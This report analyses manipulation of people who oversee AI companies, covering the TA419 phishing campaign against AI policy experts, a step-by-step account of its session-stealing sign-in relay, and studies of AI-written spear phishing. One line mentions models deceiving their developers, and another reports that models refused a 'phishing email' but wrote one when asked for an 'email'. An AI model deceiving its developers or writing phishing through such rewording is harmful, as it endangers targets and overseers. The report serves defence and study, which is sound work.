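# Targeted Manipulation of the People Who Oversee AI Companies and AI Regulation

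## Who oversees AI companies, and what an attacker could want from them

*Overseers* are people whose job is to check, constrain or regulate AI companies. A fairly small number of them oversee the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Some are employees who test their own company's models for dangerous abilities. Others sit on company boards, examine models from outside, enforce the law against the companies or advise the governments that write the law. Targeted manipulation of overseers means picking out particular people in these roles and deceiving, spying on, covertly influencing or threatening them to affect their work or get at what they know.

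Even offices with large powers over AI can have few staff. The unit that wields the European Union's new powers over advanced AI models had 36 people when those powers began in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). New York's AI oversight office got its first full-time employee a month later (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In an office that small, an attacker who fools one or two people may gain access to much of what the office knows.

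The evidence for such attacks varies in strength. Investigators have documented some attacks on overseers themselves. They have documented others only against AI companies or officials in comparable jobs, which shows that the method works but not that anyone has used it on an overseer. The remaining attacks are only plausible, meaning that somebody has the motive and the means but nobody has published a case. The lack of published cases is weak evidence that these attacks haven't happened, because the victim of a good deception may never find out.

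### Five groups of overseers

Internal safety teams have the most access of any overseers. At OpenAI, staff rate new models against the company's Preparedness Framework, a published set of thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They know which tests a model failed, which safeguards the testers got round and what the public report will leave out, and they can use models that are unavailable outside the company. That access makes them a standard case of *insider risk*, the chance that someone with legitimate access causes harm, by intent, under pressure or by mistake. Even a loyal researcher is an insider risk if they open a forged document that appears to come from a colleague.

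Safety researchers also have the legal standing to raise an alarm. Illinois forbids developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who discloses what they reasonably believe to be a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the term includes employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. California has a similar rule. An employer may prefer that its safety researchers not make such disclosures.

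An attacker could want the votes of company directors, or of members of the trusts that some companies have set up alongside their boards. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects directors to its board. A single vote can matter. In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. If one of the four had changed their mind, the others would not have had a majority. An attacker could also want the confidential material that directors see. The Illinois law, for example, requires large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) to run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns and report on it every quarter to officers and directors, except anyone the concerns implicate.

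An *outside evaluator* is an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. Two of the best known are METR, an American non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Evaluators may get access to a model before the public does. Their reputation is also valuable. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer that releases a new frontier model to publish how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing its catastrophic risks, and the company benefits if it can name a respected evaluator there.

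From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, the auditor's payment may not depend on the result, and the lead auditor must sign the report. New York is building its own expertise. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, from November 2026, describes a centre whose researchers will examine whether AI systems are safe and secure.

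Regulators can legally compel AI companies to act. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents (Article 91 of the AI Act), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101) (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, which describes the requests from the recipients' perspective.

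In the United States the work falls to three states, and each divides it between an agency that receives reports and an attorney general who can go to court:

- **California.** The Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, takes in the reports. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.
- **New York.** An office called DIGIT, inside the Department of Financial Services, handles registration and incident reports, with a 72-hour deadline. The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November 2026 and was still hiring for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. The governor signed the final version of the law in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley noted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
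- **Illinois.** The Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security has the equivalent job from the same date, also with a 72-hour deadline.

The incident reports are sensitive, but the most valuable documents in these offices are probably the quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, which large developers must submit in all three states. These cover risks from the *internal* use of models, so they may describe the dangers of systems the public has never seen. California defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Legislators evidently thought someone might try to steal the summaries. California restricts them to staff "with a specific need to know", while the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting*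 (2026) exempts them from public records requests and requires the office to protect them from unauthorised access.

New York's office may also share such reports with other government bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes doing this through a platform that financial regulators already use. States without an AI office would gain a lot from this, but it would also increase the number of logins that can open the same report.

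These offices are also vulnerable because their job includes inviting messages from strangers, so they can't simply follow the ordinary security advice to distrust unexpected ones. All three states must give the public a way to report incidents, which the Governor of California (2025) presented as one of the main things the state's law does. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool.

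Advisers in think tanks and universities can't sign laws or impose fines, but they have the trust of officials who can. California's law credits the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by scholars from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, with "sound principles for policy". Such an adviser may see drafts, know which official is undecided and have a personal email address whose messages that official will answer. Advisers often lack the security staff that a government department has. *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) reported that a group known as TA419 sent deceptive emails in 2026 to AI policy experts at think tanks, universities and law firms.

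### What an attacker could want

The easiest aim is to learn of a decision early. Advance word that the AI Office will order changes to a model would help the developer, its competitors and anyone trading its shares. The attacker only has to read confidential information, so nobody's behaviour changes in a way that might raise suspicion. Secrecy rules make such access more valuable. California's first annual report on safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and will contain only anonymised, combined information. Anyone who wants to know sooner, or to know which company had an incident, has to find out from an insider.

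Changing a decision is harder, because the overseer has to act and usually has to give reasons to colleagues. Delaying the decision may serve an attacker nearly as well. A company racing to release a product can gain a good deal from a few weeks, and an audit that needs one person's signature stops if that person is locked out of their accounts, tied up in a dispute or too frightened to sign.

An attacker can also discredit the person behind a decision instead of trying to influence the decision itself. Evaluators are the most exposed to this because they rarely have legal powers to fall back on. The Illinois rule against financial interests is a sensible safeguard, but an attacker can infer from it which accusation would most damage an auditor. A false claim of a hidden payment would only need to be believed until the argument over the audit ended.

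The last aim, stealing a company's models or research, has little to do with oversight, and the thief doesn't care about the overseer's opinions. AI companies spend heavily to protect both, and an evaluator with a login or a regulator with unredacted documents may be an easier target.

Pursuing one aim can also help with another. An attacker who steals a mailbox to learn a decision early may find an embarrassing message and later use it to discredit the mailbox's owner. The pairings in the table are judgements about where the incentives are strongest, not counts of known attacks.

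| Overseers | Example | What they hold | Most likely aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety teams | OpenAI staff who apply its Preparedness Framework | Unpublished test results, access to unreleased models, protected standing to report dangers | Reach company secrets; learn a release decision early; discredit a critic |
| Boards and trusts | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Votes, confidential reports from staff | Change or delay a decision; learn it early |
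| Outside evaluators | METR, the UK AI Security Institute | Model access, public credibility; in Illinois from 2028, an auditor's signature | Discredit the evaluator; change or delay a finding; reach company secrets |
| Regulators | EU AI Office; the state bodies in California, New York and Illinois | Confidential risk reports, power to demand information or impose penalties | Learn a decision early; delay it; reach company secrets |
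| Advisers | The working group behind California's law | Early drafts, contacts, the trust of officials | Learn a decision early; change it; discredit the adviser |

### Who might attack

States have the broadest interest, because AI policy now touches export controls and military use. They are also hard to identify with certainty. Careful *attribution*, the judgement of who is behind an attack, includes a degree of confidence. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), the security company's account of TA419, calls the group "China-aligned", but as Otto pointed out, Proofpoint did not directly link the campaign to the Chinese government. "Aligned" is a weaker claim than "directed by", and readers of such reports often confuse the two.

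Criminals mostly want money. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails in which fraudsters posed as companies' chief executives and asked the accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000. The emails included a fake invoice and a forged earlier exchange with a supplier, and the template showed signs of AI-assisted writing. This is *social engineering*, which means getting access or information by deceiving a person instead of breaking a technical defence. It is called *spear phishing* when the deceptive message is written for one chosen person or a small group. The campaign targeted ordinary companies, so it is little evidence of how often criminals target overseers. They would have a reason to do so if a state or a competitor were willing to pay for access to an evaluator's mailbox.

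Rival firms could gain from a competitor's bad audit, or from reading it before others do. Interest groups may want stricter or looser rules. A rival firm or an interest group might run an *influence campaign*, an organised effort to change what people believe or decide. Such a campaign is covert when its organisers hide its source or scale.

The overseen company is an awkward member of the list, because its overseers have to deal with it constantly and depend on it for much of what they know. After OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into another company's systems, the EU lawmaker Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a corporate blog post, as 高 reported. The complaint shows how much control a company has over when its overseers hear bad news and what they hear, though nothing in it amounts to manipulation.

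AI systems also belong on the list, since California's law already treats some cases of a model deceiving its developer as critical safety incidents, which developers must report.

### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Trying to change an overseer's mind is legitimate in itself. A regulator who never heard a company's objections would write worse rules, and open lobbying is one way of making them heard. An approach becomes manipulation when it fails any one of three tests:

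- **Deception:** the sender states something false, or sets out to create a false impression.
- **Concealment of the source:** the sender hides who is really behind the approach.
- **Coercion:** someone threatens to harm the overseer, or people close to them, unless they decide a certain way.

California's law contains a version of the deception test. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Being wrong is therefore not enough to count as deception, and if overseers treat every mistaken forecast as a lie, people will soon stop talking to them.

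Some cases are easy to classify as manipulation. For example, a stranger impersonates a well-known economist and invites a policy analyst to join a committee that does not exist. The stranger is manipulating the analyst by lying about both their identity and the committee, even though the tone is friendly and nobody has been threatened.

Suppose a professor writes to the AI Office urging it to postpone a demand for access to a model. Every statement in the letter is true and the professor believes all of it, but the letter does not mention that the model's developer funds the professor's research centre. If the professor wrote unprompted, the omission is a serious lapse of disclosure, but the official still knows who was behind the letter. If the developer suggested the letter and asked the professor not to mention its role, the same letter fails the concealment test. If the developer also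 hinted that the next grant depended on the letter, it coerced the professor as well.

The official cannot tell these versions apart by reading the letter more closely, but she can ask who paid for the research and whose idea the letter was. A false answer would decide the question under the first test.

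## Stealing logins by posing as a colleague or official

To take over an overseer's account, an attacker only needs the overseer to trust the wrong sender long enough to sign in to a website. The best-documented attempt against people who advise on AI policy is the 2026 campaign by TA419. The targets were experts on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy, so the case counts as an attack on overseers themselves. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) described Proofpoint's report of 1 October 2026 as the first public account of the group.

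### The invitations

In February 2026 TA419 wrote to an AI policy analyst at an American think tank, posing as a senior Anthropic employee. The subject line was "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude" (Markovic, 2026, *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts*). Claude is Anthropic's family of AI models, and the American military's use of it was hotly disputed at the time. AI companies ask policy analysts for comments, so the request was unremarkable. A candid answer would also have been useful to a spy, even if the analyst never visited a fake website.

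From 8 July, TA419 posed as two other people: Lynne Parker, who had been principal deputy director of the White House's science policy office, and Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. It invited people to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee", which did not exist, or to contribute to a report on AI export controls and supply chains, supposedly for the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations. Policy experts often get such invitations and build careers by accepting them. Parker was probably also a convenient choice because she had left the government, so nobody would expect her to write from a government address.

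In its July campaign, TA419 approached fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations. Proofpoint did not name them, but Reuters found one, Alex Engler, a former White House official who heads the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy. KSL's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* reports that he got an email in Parker's name inviting him to join a new AI policy project. He thought it "felt slightly, nebulously off", checked with others in the field and realised the sender was an impostor. Parker told Reuters that Engler was one of two people who had received suspicious messages in her name in early July.

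Engler pointed to no particular mistake in the email, so his suspicion is hard to teach, but others can more easily copy the way he asked around. AI policy is a small field in which people recognise one another's names, which makes an invitation from Parker attractive but also meant Engler had people to ask.

His escape is weak evidence of how the other targets fared, because someone who saw through the email could tell Reuters about it, while someone who signed in may still not know anything happened. Otto noted that the report does not state whether the group got into any account, so no break-ins are confirmed and the real number is unknown.

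### From a friendly email to an open account

The attack on the July targets was an *adversary-in-the-middle attack*, which uses a fake sign-in page that relays the real one and captures the password, the one-time code and the session cookie. A *session cookie* is a small file that keeps a user signed in, so whoever steals it can use the account without the password. TA419 worked in this order:

1. It sent a first email with no malicious link. A filter that looks for dangerous links had nothing to find, and the recipient had nothing to decide except whether to answer.
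2. It waited for a reply. People who replied had accepted the story and now expected to hear more, so the next email was no longer an unexpected message from a stranger.
3. It sent a shortened link that supposedly led to more information. The link passed through several websites and ended at an imitation of OneDrive, Microsoft's file-sharing service, with a folder of documents on show.
4. When the target clicked on a document, a Microsoft sign-in window appeared to open. The whole window was a drawing inside the attackers' page. Anyone who inspected the drawn window for signs of fraud was inspecting something the attackers had designed.
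5. The attackers' server passed everything the target typed to the real Microsoft, and passed Microsoft's responses back. Microsoft received the correct password and the correct code and approved the sign-in.
6. Microsoft then issued a session cookie, which went to the attackers' server.
7. The attackers' software accepted the "Keep me signed in" option on the target's behalf, so that the stolen session would last longer.

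A one-time code, the short number that an app or text message supplies at sign-in, doesn't stop this attack, though many people believe it does. The code stops a thief who has only bought or guessed a password, because the thief doesn't have the phone. But it shows only that the person signing in has the phone at that moment, not which website they typed the code into. In TA419's attack, the rightful owner had the phone and typed the code willingly, and the relay delivered it to Microsoft before it expired.

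After a user signs in, the website treats any browser that presents the session cookie as that user's, so that the user doesn't have to enter a password at every click. With the cookie, the attackers would not need the password or the phone again until the session ended. Even if the victim changes the password, the intruder may remain in the account unless the service also closes any open sessions. According to Mascellino, the relay also satisfies conditional access checks, which are an organisation's rules on who may sign in and under what circumstances. A passkey would have stopped the attack because it works only on the genuine website.

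Criminals with no interest in AI policy use the same method. A security notice from the University of California, San Francisco describes phishing emails with dull subject lines about compliance and account activity. Their attachments led to a fake Microsoft 365 page that stole the password, the second-factor code and the session cookie. TA419 adapted a tool that anyone can download. The technique is therefore a poor clue to who is behind an attack. TA419's distinctive effort went into choosing names, topics and recipients.

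Nothing in the accounts by Otto, Markovic, Mascellino or Reuters indicates that the attackers used AI. The word "hallucinating" in the title of Proofpoint's report is a pun on a well-known fault of chatbots and is not evidence about the attackers' tools. They hardly needed AI, since one person who followed Washington politics could have written ten such emails in an afternoon. The case therefore adds nothing to what experiments have found about how well AI-written phishing works. It does show that overseers were worth attacking by hand when only a few emails were needed.

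### The grounds for blaming a Chinese group

Proofpoint based its attribution on the malware TA419 has used, the internet infrastructure behind its attacks, and its choice of targets, which matches the priorities of Chinese intelligence.

Shared infrastructure is good evidence that one group ran several campaigns. For example, Sugue (2026) reported in *China-linked TA419 targets US AI policy experts in phishing* that several servers shared an unusual security certificate, which suggests a single concealed network. But a certificate can't show who pays for the servers, and the group hid the servers' location behind a commercial service that millions of ordinary websites use.

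Identifying the group as Chinese depends more on the malware and the targets. Dozens of governments and a fair number of companies might take an interest in American AI export controls, but TA419 had also posed as Japan's defence minister, Shinjirō Koizumi, and registered web addresses resembling that of the Japan-Taiwan Exchange Association, which handles Japan's unofficial relations with Taiwan. Few intelligence services other than China's would want to read all of these people's mail. This evidence is circumstantial, and a patient imitator could copy some of it, but it is stronger than the topic of the emails alone.

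The Chinese Embassy in Washington did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment. Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage, but that general denial is not evidence about this case. Parker said Chinese involvement made sense to her given the competition over AI, but she was judging motive and did not claim separate knowledge of the attackers.

Proofpoint sells email security, so it benefits when organisations worry about email. Engler and Parker, who have no such interest, confirmed to Reuters that the emails were real and that Parker did not send them. They could not confirm who did, so outsiders depend on Proofpoint's judgement on that point. Proofpoint's count of "fewer than ten" people may also be too low, because a security company sees attacks mainly through its own customers' systems.

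### Earlier attacks of the same kind

Posing as an expert in the victim's field was an established method long before TA419 tried it. *Social Engineering*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists Star Blizzard among the groups that set up email accounts to pose as experts. The British and American governments link Star Blizzard to Russia's security service, the FSB. In recent years, AI and AI companies have appeared more often in attackers' cover stories.

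In May 2024 a Chinese-speaking group sent AI-themed emails to fewer than ten people, all connected to what Proofpoint called a "leading U.S.-based artificial intelligence organization" (Axios, *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack*, 2024). The attackers used a free email account and tried to install a trojan, a program that looks harmless but gives the attacker control of the computer. Neither Proofpoint nor Axios named the organisation.

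That October OpenAI disclosed that a group called SweetSpecter, which it suspected of operating from China, had emailed OpenAI employees at their work and personal addresses. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file that would have installed a trojan. OpenAI said its security systems blocked the emails before they reached the company's inboxes. Proofpoint had already used the name SweetSpecter for the group behind the May emails. The two disclosures very probably concern the same attackers and may concern the same emails, so they do not count as independent signs of a trend.

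In May 2025, Keir Giles, a British specialist on Russia at the think tank Chatham House, received an invitation from someone posing as a US State Department official named Claudie Weber. The sender copied in several addresses ending in the department's real domain, which made it look as if colleagues were following the exchange. Over several weeks and more than ten emails, the sender led Giles through what seemed to be the registration for a secure government platform. Giles was actually creating app-specific passwords, which he then sent to the sender. Google offers these passwords for older programs that can't handle a second sign-in step, and anyone who has one can read the mailbox without a code.

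Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, investigated the case with Google, which locked the affected accounts. Google attributed the campaign to a Russian state-backed group and linked it, with low confidence, to APT29, a well-known Russian espionage group. Giles does not work on AI, but he does the same kind of job as an AI policy adviser, and he was deceived even though he knew Russian intelligence might be interested in him. As in TA419's fraud, the attackers went a long time without asking for anything that looked dangerous.

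Two months later somebody posed as John Moolenaar, the Republican congressman who chairs the House of Representatives' select committee on China. According to SecurityWeek, the emails came from a non-government address and asked recipients for feedback on proposed sanctions against China, saying their "insights are essential". The attachment looked like a draft of the legislation but was malware linked to APT41, a group that Proofpoint calls TA415 and that many researchers believe works for China's Ministry of State Security. It is unclear whether any recipient installed it. The attackers sent the emails a few days before American and Chinese officials met in Sweden, when advance knowledge of the American position would have been most useful. The timing fits an attempt to learn a decision early, although the decision concerned sanctions in general and not AI.

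Forged policy papers can also reach many people at once. From late December 2025 to mid-January 2026, attackers sent files that looked like American diplomatic summaries to officials in diplomacy, elections and international coordination. The security company Dream blamed a China-linked group. *Chinese phishers impersonate U.S. policy briefings* (Axios, 2026) quotes Dream's chief executive, Shalev Hulio, as saying that the campaign had infected "a lot of people", but reports that the company did not know who they were or how many. Like Proofpoint, Dream sells security, and Hulio's claim is too vague to check.

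| Date | Targets | The attackers' pretext | Did they get in? | Kind of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | People tied to one American AI organisation; OpenAI employees | An AI-related request; a ChatGPT user with a problem | OpenAI says it blocked the emails to work addresses | AI company |
| May–June 2025 | Keir Giles, Chatham House | A State Department official offering a consultation | Giles handed over working passwords | Comparable expert |
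| July 2025 | People with a view on China sanctions | John Moolenaar seeking comments on a bill | Unknown | Comparable experts and officials |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Officials in diplomacy and elections | American policy briefings | Yes, according to Dream, on an unknown scale | Comparable officials |
| February and July 2026 | AI policy experts | An Anthropic employee, Lynne Parker, Heidi Crebo-Rediker | No confirmed case | Overseers |

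### Have spies moved from company secrets to policy?

From top to bottom, the table seems to show spies turning from the people who build AI to the people who make policy about it. Consistent with this, Proofpoint told Reuters that the July 2026 emails targeted so few people, all of them in policy, that they suggested "an intelligence interest in U.S. policymaking rather than technology theft alone". Mascellino reported that Proofpoint also believes the emails probably supported Chinese intelligence gathering on how American AI policy is developing, at a time of disputes over export controls and distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

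The cases are too few and too mixed to establish that attackers in general are shifting from AI companies to policy experts. They involve several groups working for at least two countries, and different groups may have different assignments. A single group making that shift would be better evidence, but none of these groups is known to have done so.

TA419 had been spying on people in defence, energy and foreign policy since at least April 2025, and then added AI to its subjects. Sugue quoted Proofpoint's view that the AI emails were "an extension of that remit rather than a departure from it". The theft of technology also continued, since Sugue mentions recent attacks by China-aligned groups on the semiconductor and rare earth industries, which supply the makers of AI hardware.

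Interest in policy also predates the cases in the table. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the email of Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, whose department administers the export controls on AI chips. They forged the digital tokens that prove a user has signed in, so they did not need to trick anyone. If that break-in belongs in the sequence, an attack on a senior official with power over AI hardware came before the emails to AI company staff, and the apparent order no longer holds.

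The first public report on TA419 came about seventeen months after the group's first known activity. Other groups may have been writing to AI policy experts in 2024 without anyone noticing, or the victims may have noticed and kept quiet.

The evidence does show that by 2026 at least one espionage group considered American thinking about AI regulation and export controls worth several rounds of careful impersonation, and Proofpoint expects this to continue. That is enough for an adviser to decide how carefully to treat the next invitation, whether or not there is a trend.

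### What an attacker can do with a stolen mailbox

A Microsoft 365 account usually gives access to a person's files and calendar as well as their email. No public evidence shows whether TA419 ever got into an account, or what it did if so. The clearest evidence of what spies do with policy people's mailboxes comes from Star Blizzard. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies in four other countries described its habits in a December 2023 advisory. The victims were politicians, academics, journalists and think tank staff, who are comparable to AI overseers. Each of the uses below is plausible against overseers themselves but undocumented.

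The simplest use of a stolen account is to read its email. Star Blizzard copied emails and attachments, and set up forwarding rules so that it kept receiving new messages after it had left the account. An AI policy adviser's mailbox might hold a draft rule with an official's comments, which an attacker could read there even if the official's own security was excellent. This is hard for a regulator to prevent, because it can set security rules for its own staff but can't make an outside adviser, such as a university professor, follow them.

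An attacker who gets into a mailbox can also learn who trusts whom. Star Blizzard took victims' contact lists and mailing lists and used them to choose its next targets. Old emails also show who introduced two people, whom an official consults before a difficult decision and what tone they take with each other. An attacker could use this to work out whose name would get a quick reply from a particular person at the EU's AI Office. TA419 already knew whose names would impress AI policy experts, though it could have learned that from conference programmes and staff pages.

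With that knowledge, the attacker can write as the victim. Star Blizzard sent further phishing emails from accounts it had taken over. These are much harder to catch than emails from someone posing as Lynne Parker, because the address is genuine and the message may continue a conversation that began months earlier. If a recipient replies to ask whether the sender is genuine, the attacker may reassure them, so recipients have to check through another channel, such as by calling a number they already had.

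An attacker with this access could also try to change a decision. Suppose a regulator asks an outside expert to comment on a draft safety requirement. The attacker could reply from the expert's account, in the same conversation, and return the draft with one threshold raised without mentioning it. The change would appear to come from the expert. Nobody has published a case of this happening to an AI overseer. It would also be riskier for the attacker than only reading the expert's messages, since the regulator might mention the change to the expert.

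The last use is a selective leak, in which the attacker publishes the most damaging messages and withholds those that would explain them. The British government said in December 2023 that Star Blizzard had broken into the Institute for Statecraft, a British think tank, in 2018, and later into the account of its founder, Christopher Donnelly. The documents stolen in both break-ins then became public.

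Leaked documents may have been altered. In 2016 attackers stole the password of David Satter, an American journalist who writes about Russia, and a pro-Russian group later published material from his mailbox. Citizen Lab compared one published document with the original and found that somebody had altered it so that a project producing articles for a single broadcaster looked like a much wider effort to place stories critical of the Russian government. The rest of the document was real, which made the additions easier to believe.

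An attacker could use the same method to plant a false claim of a hidden payment among real emails stolen from an AI evaluator. To disprove it, the evaluator might have to publish the original document, including confidential findings that the attacker chose not to leak.

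## What AI adds to deception: written messages, cloned voices and faked video

TA419 approached so few people that it could write every email by hand. AI is more useful to an attacker who wants to reach a whole agency, writes clumsy English or has to sound like a particular person. Deceiving an overseer can involve researching the target, writing in the right language and tone, answering replies, and imitating a voice or a face. AI makes each of these tasks easier and lets one attacker do them for many targets at once. Researchers have measured AI's effect on researching targets and writing messages far more carefully than its effect on the other tasks. Their subjects were mostly students and university staff, who are more like policy advisers than like regulators.

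### Researching a target and writing to them

In 2023 people were still better than AI at writing phishing emails. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested several kinds of email on 112 people. Between 30% and 44% of recipients clicked on the link in emails written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, while between 69% and 79% clicked on the link in emails that people designed using expert rules about credibility and relevance.

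A year later, the difference seemed to have disappeared. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a tool that automated the whole process. Given a person's university and field of study, it searched the web, wrote a profile, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of the time, write an email. The profile was accurate and useful for 88% of people, but for 4% it described the wrong person.

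The researchers recruited 101 people in and around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails and split them at random into four groups. A generic scam email got clicks from 12% of its group, compared with 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for the AI's emails and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked.

One of the tool's sample profiles describes a co-author of the paper as "deeply interested in the intricacies of artificial intelligence", particularly AI safety. A sample email to a co-author praises a recent paper, proposes a collaboration and links to the "project details". Less than two years later, TA419 sent similar invitations to AI policy experts.

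The experiment is weaker evidence that AI equals a human expert than the matching 54% click rates suggest. Each group had about 25 people, so the result would fit a true click rate anywhere from roughly 35% to 72%. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person, so the experiment compared individually tailored AI emails with a good human-written template.

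The study is much better evidence that AI beats generic spam, and does so cheaply. The AI services charged about four cents per email, while the researchers needed 34 minutes per target when they did the same work by hand for four people. Most models refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when the researchers asked for an "email". A good phishing email and a genuine invitation may differ only in the sender's intent, so a model has little basis for telling them apart. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, is newer but reports on the same 101 people.

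In a far larger experiment, people again did better than AI. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent phishing emails to 7,741 staff of the Technical University of Braunschweig as part of its regular security training. If a search for someone's email address turned up public information, the software read the top five results, wrote a profile, picked an invented sender and composed an email, typically a conference invitation or an offer of collaboration. Most other staff got a generic email, either a password-reset message based on the university's own training or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o. A senior phishing researcher also wrote personal emails to 100 randomly chosen people, with five minutes to research each person and two to write the email.

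| Kind of email | Emails sent | Clicks, as a share of delivered emails |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personal, by AI | 3,310 | 10.4% |
| Personal, by a person | 100 | 24.2% |

(The paper itself gives 10.0% for the AI's personal emails, because for that group it divides by emails sent.) The AI's personal emails cost about three cents each.

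Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, but this probably overstates its effect. Only staff with public information about them could receive personalised emails, while most generic emails went to staff without any, who clicked less. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 staff who had public information, and click rates in those subgroups ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% and averaged about 6%. Among similar staff, then, personalisation came closer to doubling the click rate than to tripling it, which would still be worth three cents an email to an attacker.

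In other respects the experiment probably understates the danger. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming. The AI models were small enough to run on a single graphics card and much weaker than the best models of late 2026. When the researchers tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it produced better profiles.

Staff with the most public information clicked least, at about 6%, against 12% to 13% for the others. The researchers found that with more material to work from, the models paraphrased more and kept fewer specific details, which made the emails vaguer. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that prominent people are more careful. An attacker can fix the vagueness with a better model, so the result isn't reassuring for overseers, who often have long public records of speeches, papers and testimony.

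Personal detail also seems to make people less wary. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had people rate 35 AI-written emails based on public social media posts. The more personal an email seemed, the less suspicious they found it. Such ratings are weaker evidence than how people treat emails in their own inboxes.

Click rates from one experiment are a poor guide to how another group of people would respond. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, report that AI-written emails compromised 11% of 108 older volunteers, about a fifth of the rate among the mostly academic volunteers in the 2024 experiment. The emails, recruitment and settings all differed, so this gap is not good evidence that pensioners are five times harder to fool than students. Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable than the absolute rates.

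Vendors' figures deserve less trust than academic ones. Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, announced in March 2025 that its AI had become 24% more effective at phishing than its human experts. Its tests covered far more people than the academic ones, but Hoxhunt designed and ran them, and it profits if the results worry customers. The 24% is also a relative difference, so an increase from 2% to 2.5% in the share of people fooled would be about as large.

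AI can also screen emails for phishing, and existing filters have plenty of room for improvement. The Braunschweig university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails from the experiment. In the 2024 experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of 363 phishing emails without flagging any of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen is too few to show that it rarely flags legitimate email, since a filter that wrongly flagged one in ten would still have a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18.

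### What a click measures

The click rates in these experiments are higher than the share of people who would lose an account, though neither Heiding's nor Czybik's team measured by how much. A click means only that someone opened a link, and a target also had to sign in to lose an account to TA419. Some people would have stopped before signing in, others click out of curiosity, and some security software opens links automatically.

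Click rates also don't measure deceptions that need no link. Keir Giles, the Russia specialist, created the passwords himself and sent them to the attackers. A regulator who answers a friendly question about a draft rule may give an attacker everything they want. TA419's first emails contained no malicious link, so an experiment that counted clicks would have scored them as failures.

### Keeping up a conversation

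In a long deception like the one against Giles, the attacker has to answer promptly, remember what the target said and never sound hurried. That limits how many targets one attacker can handle.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested whether AI could take over the messaging in romance-baiting, a fraud in which scammers win a stranger's trust before asking for money. Criminal gangs currently run these frauds with large numbers of workers, many of them trafficked, who each manage dozens of chats. In the experiment, participants exchanged messages for seven days with human operators or an AI, without knowing that AI was involved. They trusted the AI more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human operators.

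A chat with a friendly stranger is easier to sustain than a discussion of export controls with an expert, who may ask about a mutual colleague. Still, the result suggests that weeks of attentive correspondence no longer show that the sender has put much effort into the relationship. A few years ago, an adviser might reasonably have taken such correspondence as a sign of good faith.

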